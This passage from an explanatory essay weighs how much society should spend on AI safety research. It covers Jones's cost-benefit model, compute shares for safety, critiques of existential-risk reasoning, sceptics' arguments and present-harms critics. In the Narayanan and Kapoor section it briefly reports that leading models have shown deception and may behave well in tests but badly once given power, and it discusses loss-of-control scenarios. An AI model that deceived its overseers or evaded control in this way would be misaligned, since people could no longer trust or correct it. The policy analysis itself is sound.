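With these values, a country that spends 10% of GDP a year for ten years spends one year's GDP in total, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. If it spends 20% a year, the risk falls to 0.625%. The second year's worth of GDP removes only half as much risk as the first, and no amount of money will bring the risk below 0.5%. Jones finds that the best choice is 15.8% of GDP a year, which leaves a risk of 0.67%.

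Jones then changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption changed | Best spending (% of GDP a year) | Risk that remains (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8 | 0.67 |
| Initial risk 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39 |
| Initial risk 2% | 23.2 | 1.20 |
| Spending can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93 |
| Spending can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8 | 0.39 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93 |
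| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57 |
| Danger comes in 5 years | 16.9 | 0.78 |
| Danger comes in 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62 |
| A future generation as large as the present one also counts | 29.5 | 0.56 |

The initial risk and the share of it that money can remove make the most difference. Raising either from its low value to its high one multiplies the best amount to spend by roughly three or more. The date matters less, because a country with more time can spend less each year. The best amount falls if research works badly, but it also falls if research works very well, because a smaller programme can then remove most of the risk that spending can remove. If research is five times less effective than in the baseline, the best amount is zero.

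Because the true values are unknown, Jones ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random, including initial risks from 0% to 2%. The optimal level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. When initial risks could be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%, still with no weight on future generations. Jones said in an interview for Stanford's business school that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now" (Gilson, 2026). Gilson puts 1% of US GDP at more than $310 billion a year.

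### A problem with the units

These results are too large for the full model's inputs, which don't justify the spending in a simple comparison of costs and benefits. In the baseline, spending a year's GDP cuts the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. If a life is valued at $10 million, that cut is worth $25,000 per person, but the spending costs about $85,000 per person.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The formula measures spending against income over a whole ten-year period but measures the value of life in single years of consumption, which in the baseline makes life look ten times as valuable as it should. When both are measured in single years, the best spending for a 1% risk is zero. Spending 8.3% and 15.8% of GDP is then best for initial risks of 5% and 10%, rather than 0.5% and 1%. The best spending would be above zero in far fewer of the main simulations.

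Jones notes that the median estimates of the risk in the survey by Grace and colleagues were 5% or 10%, depending on the question. A reader who trusts those estimates can still defend very large budgets, but one who puts the risk at 1% needs a better reason to expect the research to work.

In a talk in August 2025, Jones said that a smaller sum, $100 billion a year or a third of 1% of GDP, was straightforward to justify. Over ten years that would cost each American about $3,000. If a life is valued at $10 million, and ignoring discounting, the spending would be worthwhile if it lowered everyone's risk of death by 3 in 10,000. Jones's baseline function gives a reduction of only about 1 in 10,000 for the same money. The case for $100 billion a year can therefore depend on whether a trillion dollars of research would reduce the risk by three times as much as Jones assumed.

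### The weakest input

Nobody can tell from data how much safety spending would reduce the risk. The value of a life can be estimated from decades of evidence about wages and purchases. Estimates of the risk vary widely, but researchers have surveyed large numbers of experts. Jones let the effectiveness of spending take almost any value in the simulations, so that spending a year's GDP might remove anywhere from none to 99% of the removable risk. The shape of the function relating spending to risk reduction is also a guess. The first few billion dollars might solve the easiest problems and reduce risk far more than the formula implies, or researchers might spend the money on the wrong problems.

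The economist Li Gan writes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) that nobody has measured how much danger a given amount of safety research averts. In Gan's model, the productivity of that research can determine whether a regulator can keep its promises to hold the monthly chance of catastrophe below a ceiling and to delay AI development by no more than 12 months. In Gan's scenario, safety research must halve the danger almost six times to meet the ceiling. Each halving takes 2.9 months even if a company devotes all its computing power to the work, so meeting the ceiling takes at least 17 months. The limit on delay allows development to last 30 months in all. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy could keep both promises.

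Gan based the assumed productivity on judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than on measurements. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued that today's models make safety research much more productive than it was a few years ago. Gan accepts this as grounds for optimism but points out that it gives regulators no number to use.

### A third of research budgets

A funder that cannot estimate how effective safety research will be can instead choose what share of its budget to spend on it. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), published in Science in May 2024, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to spend "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" on safety and ethical use. They described this as comparable to what those companies and funders spend on capabilities, and estimated that only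 1–3% of AI publications were about safety.

Bengio and colleagues argued for the one-third figure without calculating it from a model. They said that being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too early, and that more research might help because so few people had worked on many of the problems. They also said that they did not know whether technical work could solve those problems in time. The figure is best read as a judgement that companies putting most of their effort into making systems stronger should put a comparable effort into making them safe.

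The proposal covers reducing bias, representing the values of different populations and defending against misuse, as well as controlling very capable systems. A company could therefore meet the target while spending little on existential risk. Because the target is a share of research budgets, it also grows with the industry, whether or not the danger grows. A third of all AI research budgets would reach Jones's $100 billion only if those budgets totalled $300 billion.

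Some proposals set safety research's share as a percentage of computing power, which frontier AI companies need for safety research, capabilities research and serving customers. OpenAI pledged in 2023 to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured by then on aligning superintelligence, over four years. The AI Futures Project has suggested at least 25% for published safety research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers who should give up the computing power. Taking it from customers reduces their services without slowing AI development, while taking it from capabilities research delays better models, which also hurts customers. Taking it from customers does less harm when they could use most of the computing power that capabilities research frees up once it reaches its goal.

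In Gan's baseline, shifting computing power from customers to safety research early cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. Those figures depend on the same unmeasured productivity. Regulators would also struggle to enforce any such share of computing power for safety, because they can count chips but cannot easily tell safety research from capabilities research.

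### Objections to the reasoning

All these calculations multiply a very large loss by a probability that nobody can verify. Critics object that such expected-value reasoning lets tiny chances of enormous outcomes dominate every decision, a problem philosophers call fanaticism. Under such reasoning, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of a large enough loss could justify any expense.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley use ordinary government cost-benefit analysis and count only deaths, not lost future generations. They propose spending $400 billion over ten years on measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They estimate that this would cut the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by at least a tenth of a percentage point, saving about 181,500 American lives on average. Even with a low value for each life and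 a steep discount for the delay, they value the benefit at $646 billion. About 80% of it goes to Americans already alive.

They respond to uncertainty by arguing that the estimates need not be accurate as long as the risk exceeds some low value. This works against someone who says that the probability might be 0.5% or 5%, but not against someone who thinks it might be one in a million. The tenth of a point is also their own judgement. They can support their pandemic estimates with how often diseases as bad as Covid-19 occur, but they concede that their AI estimates are the most speculative. AI research and governance make up at most $10 billion of the package, so the package could succeed overall even if the AI part was not worthwhile. But on the same cautious assumptions, $10 billion would pay for itself by cutting the chance of catastrophe by only about 1.5 in 100,000.

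Some supporters of safety funding go further and claim that preventing extinction is worth almost any cost because trillions of people might live in the future. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that this claim conflicts with the belief that extinction is likely. Suppose every century of human life has the value *v* and carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. Surviving the present century is then worth *v/r*, the total value humanity can expect from then on. An action that cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises the chance of survival by *fr*, so it is worth *fr* times *v/r*, or *fv*, which does not depend on *r*. Cutting the risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century of human life, whether the risk was 20% or 2%. A higher risk means the action prevents more of it, but humanity can also expect a shorter future because later centuries are just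 as dangerous.

The far future regains its enormous value only if the danger soon passes. Thorstad calculates that if a 20% risk per century lasts for two centuries and then drops to 0.01%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries of human life. If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, the same cut is worth a tenth of a century. Thorstad sees little evidence that the danger will pass so quickly, but accepts that advanced AI itself could end it. A companion paper, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023), argues that common estimates also go wrong by ignoring other risks and changes in population. *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction* (Ord 2014) had already found that, in a simple model, the value of reducing risk is large but not overwhelming.

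Thorstad's criticism undermines claims that safety research should outrank every other cause. It does not affect the main results of Jones or of Shulman and Thornley, which rest on the lives of people alive now. A tenth of a century of human life is still a large gain. Shulman and Thornley advise against using the far-future argument in politics, because it would justify sacrifices that voters would never accept.

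*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that Jones's work assumes misaligned AI would be deadly and ignores the incentives that a superintelligence might have to help people. Anyone who accepts this objection can put a lower risk into the model, and if the risk is low enough, the recommended spending falls to zero. But the objection doesn't address all of the risk, because Jones also counts people who might use AI to build a biological weapon.

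Another challenge comes from Jones's own earlier work. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asked what chance of extinction people should accept in exchange for much faster economic growth. If AI raised growth to 10% a year, people who gain the same satisfaction from each doubling of income would accept a 33% chance of extinction. People who care less about extra consumption once they are comfortable would accept at most 2%. But if AI also halved death rates by curing diseases such as cancer, even these cautious people would accept about 25%, because a person who will otherwise die of cancer loses less by gambling on AI. Jones told SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, that this jump in acceptable risk was "the surprise".

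The finding counts against long delays more than against safety spending. The earlier model is about whether to develop AI at all, while the later one is about how best to make AI less dangerous, assuming that development will go ahead. Someone willing to accept a 25% risk in return for a cure would still pay to reduce that risk to 10%. *'The AI Dilemma'*, an extension of the model for effective altruists, adds the option of pausing deployment to work on safety and allows the economy to grow without advanced AI. Allowing for such growth weakens the case for accepting a high risk, because people can still become richer without taking it.

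## The view that the danger is too distant or too unclear to fund

In Jones's model, the best budget for safety research is zero if the danger is small enough or the research achieves too little. Many sceptics think one of these is true. Some expect dangerous AI to be so far off that work on it can wait. Some think nobody can make a machine safe before knowing how it will work. Others expect AI to spread through society slowly enough for people to deal with problems as they appear. Evidence against one of these arguments may not weaken the others.

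### Overpopulation on Mars

In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. Mars might one day be overcrowded, he argued, but nobody had landed there yet. A few months earlier Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, had called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI emerging in the next few hundred years.

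Brooks thought people overestimate machines because they judge a machine's performance as they would a person's. Someone who can tell that a photograph shows people playing frisbee will also know roughly how big a frisbee is and that it isn't food. A program can label the same photograph correctly without having any of that knowledge. An impressive result on one task is therefore weak evidence of how close AGI is.

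Ng did not rule out dangerous machines in the far future. The argument is that today's problems should come first. Good researchers are scarce, and those who study a remote danger are not solving those problems. Later researchers will have better tools and will know what kind of machine they are dealing with.

The Mars comparison assumes that people will see the danger long before it becomes serious. Mars can't become overcrowded by surprise, because settlers would have to keep arriving for decades. Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, later proposed signs that could give people similar warning of AGI. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists these signs, which include fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and limited versions of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Etzioni thought it would be too late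 by the time a machine passed the full test.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write that language models can arguably already pass the full test, and that passing it means less than people once expected. Warning signs are useful only if people agree beforehand on what they mean and how to respond.

In 2016 most AI researchers seem to have thought work on AI safety could wait. Slate Star Codex reports a survey in which 63% rated the alignment problem less valuable to work on now than other problems in the field, and only about 8% rated it more valuable. But two supporters of early research wrote for the World Economic Forum in 2014 that they expected human-level AI later than AI scientists generally did. They wanted to start anyway because they thought the research and coordination would take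 several decades, as with climate change.

### The 2016 poll

Etzioni tried to show with data that experts did not share Bostrom's fears. In March 2016 AAAI sent an anonymous one-question survey on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its fellows, senior researchers honoured for sustained contributions to the field. The question, as given in AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, was "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" The survey quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Eighty fellows (41%) replied.

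| Answer | Share of replies (%) | Number of replies |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0 | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5 | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5 | 54 |
| Never | 25 | 20 |

Etzioni reported the results in MIT Technology Review that September, under a headline denying that experts saw superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity. He concluded that superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon, because 92.5% of the fellows had chosen "more than 25 years" or "never".

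Dafoe and Russell replied in MIT Technology Review that the poll had not asked about any threat. Russell had taken part and answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had counted one of the best-known people worried about AI as evidence that experts were not worried. Bostrom also expected a longer wait than the typical respondent in his own survey. Dafoe and Russell added that Etzioni could equally have reported that 75% of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable. A fellow who expected it in 2045 would also have given the same answer as one who expected it in the year 3000.

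Dafoe and Russell took their evidence about the threat itself from the earlier poll by Müller and Bostrom, which had asked about consequences. More than half of the most-cited researchers who answered gave at least a 15% chance that human-level machines would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. Only 29 of the 100 researchers replied, and a "bad" outcome could fall far short of catastrophe, which weakens this evidence. The two polls produced fairly similar dates. The median reply from the most-cited group gave a 50% chance of human-level machines by 2050, which was then 37 years away.

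Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, but still held that scientists should judge claims about AI risk by data. His data were good evidence that senior researchers expected a long wait, but not that they thought the danger could be ignored in the meantime.

### How the forecasts turned out

Nobody can yet check forecasts of when AGI will arrive, but many forecasts of shorter-term progress can now be checked, and most underestimated it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts with 18 months of events. Many of Todd's own forecasts also underestimated progress, even though he had argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030. Todd co-founded the effective altruist careers charity 80,000 Hours.

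| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | AI reached it in April 2026 |
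| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solving a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of more than 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | None by late 2026 (most forecasters) | None so far |

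Superforecasters, the people with the best records of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Only the leaders of AI companies mostly expected progress too soon, and not by much. Anyone who expected their six-month promises to take six to eighteen months would have done well. Company leaders have an obvious interest in promising a lot, but over this period people who dismissed their forecasts as hype made the larger mistake.

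In *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had reached about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised that figure to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's transition from fully automated coding to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to mid-2029, though they expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it. The scenario underestimated revenue, giving the largest AI company $38 billion a year on an annualised basis in September 2026, when Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $65 billion.

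METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure. On METR's original chart, the horizon doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The updated chart adds much longer tasks and still shows exponential growth in some abilities.

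AI may also bring the danger closer by speeding up AI research itself. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's investigation of this at Anthropic. METR found that capabilities there were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI itself probably caused most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check these findings properly. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

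The best case for a longer wait now comes from data on ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the benchmark trend with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. The trend implied that in September 2026 AI could complete 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. The company figures imply that, at the same success rate, AI could complete real research tasks of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. This comparison exaggerates the gap because the 26.7 hours is extrapolated from other test scores. Todd expected METR's own figure for 80% success to reach about 6 hours by the end of 2026, but even that is 30 times OpenAI's figure. Naam also discusses the objections that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible and that Anthropic may be further ahead.

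AI is also weaker at work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train AI intensively on mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answers, but it cannot check the choice of a new research direction in the same way.

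A sceptic can still reasonably doubt that AGI will arrive in the next few years. Brooks's estimate of a few hundred years is much harder to defend, and so is relying on experts who expect slow progress, since their short-term forecasts have mostly underestimated progress. Even a long wait for AGI would not justify delaying safety research if the research takes just as long.

### A turbojet in 1930

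LeCun, one of the deep-learning pioneers who signed the 2015 letter, makes an argument that doesn't depend on when human-level AI arrives. In 2023, as Meta's chief AI scientist, he told the BBC that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking how to make a turbojet safe in 1930, when nobody had built one. Engineers later made jets extremely reliable by building them, finding out how they failed and improving them. A jet-safety researcher in 1930 would have had to guess at the temperatures, the materials and the ways a turbine blade can break, and would probably have guessed wrong. LeCun also expects human-level AI to need a different design from today's language models, which he thinks lack a good understanding of the physical world. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), he considers the probability of an existential catastrophe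 effectively zero.

FLI's first grants for safety research under-represented deep learning, which gives LeCun some support. But people can understand part of the problem without knowing the machine's design. Dafoe and Russell wrote that the danger comes from deploying an optimiser more intelligent than the people who set its objectives. Wiener had described this danger in 1960, when nobody knew what such a machine would look like. A solution may still depend on the details of the design.

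The turbojet comparison also assumes that engineers can learn from accidents. After a jet crashes, they can study the wreckage and build a better jet. They could not do the same after an AI accident that killed everyone or permanently took control away from people. LeCun's argument is therefore much stronger for ordinary failures than for existential ones.

Whether LeCun's argument counts against safety research today depends on whether AGI will resemble current models. If it does, researchers already have early versions to test, and LeCun's reasoning supports funding those tests. If AGI needs a new design, some of today's work on language models may be as misdirected as a 1930 study of jet safety. Only 27% of the 111 experts in Field's survey agreed that existing methods could produce AGI, though safety researchers were more inclined to agree than academics. AI's progress since then makes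 it more plausible that existing methods could be enough. Still, a model that solves famous problems in mathematics may lack other abilities that AGI requires, and high scores don't show that the same methods will supply them.

In 2015, Etzioni also said that the popular fear of AI "equates intelligence with autonomy" (quoted in Marginal Revolution, *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?*, 2015). He is right that a very intelligent system might only answer questions and never act on its own, but this is less reassuring now that companies compete to build agents that carry out long tasks unsupervised.

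### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities may keep growing indefinitely. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal. They think it may transform the world, but over decades and with people in charge.

Narayanan and Kapoor treat inventing AI methods, building useful products and adopting those products as separate steps. A laboratory can improve a model in months, but a hospital that wants to use it has to test it, retrain staff and satisfy regulators. They studied about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods.

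This kind of caution is often sensible. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had seemed accurate in testing but missed two-thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis.

Even harmless technologies can spread slowly. Electricity did not measurably raise productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise work to benefit from it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but only for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

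Narayanan and Kapoor say this reasoning would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, because they think the benefits and risks come mainly from AI's use. METR's rising time horizons therefore can't refute it. Todd's scoring supports the economic part of their argument, since AI beat nearly every forecast of its abilities without any large effect on GDP or employment. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepted their account of the labour market, though he disagrees with them about risk.

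Narayanan and Kapoor apply similar reasoning to loss of control, arguing that an organisation will let AI make important decisions only after it has done well at minor ones. If someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it steals them, its owner will shut it down long before anyone puts it in charge of a factory. They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the true risk might be zero and that further research could establish whether it is. They compare it with the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth until better measurements resolved the uncertainty.

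The difficulty is that an AI system may behave well in tests but badly once it has power. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but treat it as an engineering problem. They say developers can look inside a model, which an outside attacker usually can't do with a target, and can use other AI systems to catch it lying. But they add that the value of looking inside depends partly on how much people invest in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Their reassurance therefore relies on funding for this kind of safety research.

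They want most of the defence to come from resilience, meaning a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Alignment can't stop most misuse, they argue, because a model asked for a persuasive email has no information about whether a marketer or a fraudster will send it. Email filters and secure browsers work whether or not AI wrote the message, and companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders whether or not the customer used AI.

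Narayanan and Kapoor want more money for research on risks, and they say they are "not against model alignment", which has made chatbots less offensive and more useful. They would spend more of the money on questions such as how criminals and terrorists use AI. They also reject attempts to set policy by multiplying the probability of a catastrophe by the harm it would cause, because there are no comparable past events and no precise model from which to estimate the probability. If they are right, Jones's calculations have no reliable starting point, but it doesn't follow that nothing should be spent.

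### Where slow adoption offers less protection

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute), their May 2026 reply to Thompson, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that slow adoption does little to protect against attackers. A criminal with a new hacking tool doesn't have to retrain a workforce or wait for a regulator. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to leave schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. They still prefer building resilience to restricting model releases, because rivals and freely available models catch up with the best systems within months.

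AI companies may be another exception. They can use a new model in their own research as soon as they have built it, without the slow process a hospital goes through. If METR is right about Anthropic, fast adoption has already begun where a loss of control would worry safety researchers most. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without aligning it. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on LessWrong, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies.

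Narayanan and Kapoor also think people working with AI will remain about as capable as any AI, which would make control much easier. As one testable example, they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly in teams, at forecasting events such as elections. De Neufville (2026), who had written a year earlier that AI couldn't compete with the best people, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI systems held five of the top ten places in a leading forecasting tournament by August 2026. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI now equals or beats the best human forecasters on traditional questions. Its skill at conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a market crash, is still uncertain.

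The prediction has not quite failed, because AI has matched the best people but not clearly outperformed them. But it reached that level within about 18 months of the essay and is still improving. If it becomes much better than the best people, Narayanan and Kapoor will lose one of their two main examples of work that they thought people already did nearly as well as possible. The other example is persuading people to act against their own interests.

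The choice between resilience and alignment matters most where one makes the other harder. Releasing powerful models openly gives defenders better tools and prevents a few companies from controlling the technology, but nobody can withdraw an open model that turns out to be dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend such measures cautiously and want governments to be ready to change course. They also list measures that would help whether or not AI is a normal technology, including research on risks, early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. In 2026 they wrote that governments had been slow to act on resilience, and that the US government had taken no concrete action even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency and legal protection for safety research.

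## The view that present harms should come first

Some critics of AI safety funding argue that AI already in use harms identifiable people, mostly those with the least power. In their view, talk of a future catastrophe draws attention and money away from these people and flatters the companies that build AI.

Few people in the dispute deny that present harms exist. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) cites face-analysis software that made more errors on some groups than on others, a health algorithm that referred too few Black patients for care, and language models with a covert prejudice against a dialect. People disagree about whether these harms should take priority over the risk of catastrophe, and whether society has to choose between them.

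### The "Stochastic Parrots" statement

In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published a paper on the dangers of large language models. "Stochastic Parrots", as the paper is known, argues that such a model strings likely words together without understanding them, like a parrot. Gebru, who helped lead Google's work on AI ethics, lost her job there in the dispute over the paper.

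The Future of Life Institute cited the paper in its March 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. Three days later, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023) endorsed some of the letter's proposals, such as helping people tell synthetic media from real media, but objected that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way. Gebru, Bender and colleagues wrote that AI companies exploit workers and take data on a massive scale, that synthetic media spreads prejudice and pollutes public information, and that power is becoming concentrated among a few people.

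They also named the people they had in mind, including immigrants who face "digital border walls", workers traumatised by filtering the output of AI systems, artists whose work is taken by companies, and gig workers who struggle to pay their bills. They wanted these people to have a say in decisions about AI, which they thought should not be left to technology executives or to academics funded largely by Silicon Valley. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't ..."

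Gebru and colleagues think that describing AI as a powerful mind makes people trust it too much and blame it for what its makers do. They want laws that require companies to disclose their training data and model designs and hold them accountable for what their products produce. They don't ask for research money, so they fear competition for lawmakers' time at least as much as competition for grants.

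Gebru still holds this view. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she said that the heads of AI companies market "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent and lobby to regulate themselves, so that nobody can hold them liable under existing laws. She called this "regulatory capture". Later that month The Paper (澎湃新闻, 2026), a Chinese news site, published an interview with her under a headline pleading that "model out of control" must not become a company's excuse. It noted that AI executives had signed voluntary safety standards at the White House in September after weeks of warning that their own products might be destructive.

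Other writers have extended the charge. In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) wrote that presenting a choice between AI apocalypse and AI redemption leaves out data centres and AI weapons, while executives get very rich. In *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, Duran (2026) asked whether the whole storyline was a marketing scheme for seizing natural resources and power.

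The claim that companies exaggerate what AI can do is weaker than it was in 2023. Todd compared forecasts with events and found that company leaders were slightly too optimistic, while almost everyone else expected too little. A system can also be unreliable at everyday tasks and still become dangerous. But the argument about liability doesn't depend on how capable AI is, because a company gains from weak rules either way. The executives' motives also don't show whether the danger is real. Hinton, for example, has given similar warnings since leaving Google.

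### Nature's editorial and a reply

In June 2023 the editors of the scientific journal Nature urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They compared such talk to a magician's sleight of hand that draws attention away from the real issues. They also thought the image of an all-powerful machine helped technology companies by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation.

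The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Connelly, the centre's director, replied in *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023). They called it absurd to assume that people can't worry about two things at once. They added that the two kinds of risk are connected. For instance, if algorithms designed to addict people to their devices are worsening mental health, society will find it harder to deal with every other threat.

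Price (2024) argues more generally in *Big bang, low bar* that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency departments, for example, test many healthy people with chest pain because missing a heart attack is so much worse than running an unnecessary test. Price also cites the 1986 Space Shuttle *Challenger* disaster, in which seven crew members died after managers overruled engineers who had warned against launching in the cold. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers there put the actual risk at about 1 in 100.

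For AI, Price suggests a very crude upper limit of 1 in 10 million, roughly the rate of serious accidents per commercial flight. On this view, people who want to dismiss the danger bear most of the burden of proof, and Nature's editors could not have met it.

This is a good answer to anyone who would ignore the danger completely, but it doesn't show how to divide a budget. Someone can accept that a small chance of extinction deserves serious study and still think the next million dollars should go to auditing hospital software. Price accepts that time and money are limited, and argues that studying both kinds of risk together would waste less of them.

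### Unreal, less urgent or a distraction

Critics often combine three claims that need different evidence:

- The future danger is imaginary.
- The danger may be real, but present harms are more urgent.
- Attention and money spent on the future danger come at the expense of present harms.

Gebru and her co-authors call the feared "powerful digital minds" "imaginary", and in 2026 Gebru still considered claims of existential risk overblown. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, warned against "sci-fi" that is "dressed up as science". El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, challenges recent predictions of catastrophe that rest on the reasoning of Good and Bostrom. Nature's editors contrasted talk of existential risk with discussion of "actual risks", which implies, without quite asserting, that existential risk is not real. The existence of present harms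 does not refute the arguments that the danger is real, so anyone who calls it imaginary has to answer those arguments.

*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority? (2023)*, a reply to the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, compares the urgency of extinction from AI with that of a pandemic that was still under way, a nuclear threat made imminent by the war in Ukraine, and climate change that had probably already begun. It argues that if the signatories really thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company heads among them should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments.

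That is a hard challenge for company heads, and rapid progress since 2023 has made it harder. It is less of a problem for a researcher who accepts the lead-time argument that work on a later danger can be urgent now. Many AI researchers do seem more concerned about nearer problems. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that researchers in the University College London survey named malicious use and misinformation far more often than existential risk.

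The case for putting present harms first also has a moral side, which does not depend on a forecast. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes the fear of "deferred justice", in which people whom AI harms today must wait for fairness until someone has dealt with a speculative danger. The usual reply is that a catastrophe would kill those people too. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said in 2023 that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". Hinton called the replacement of people by smarter machines "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". Silva and Oduro quote both remarks, which give critics some reason to expect that people will rank present harms below catastrophic risks.

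The claim about competition is the most widely shared of the three and the easiest to test. Its supporters include Gebru's group and Nature's editors. Ethicists in the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* also support it. They think predictions of distant disasters do the public a disservice by shifting its focus.

### What frightening headlines do to public concern

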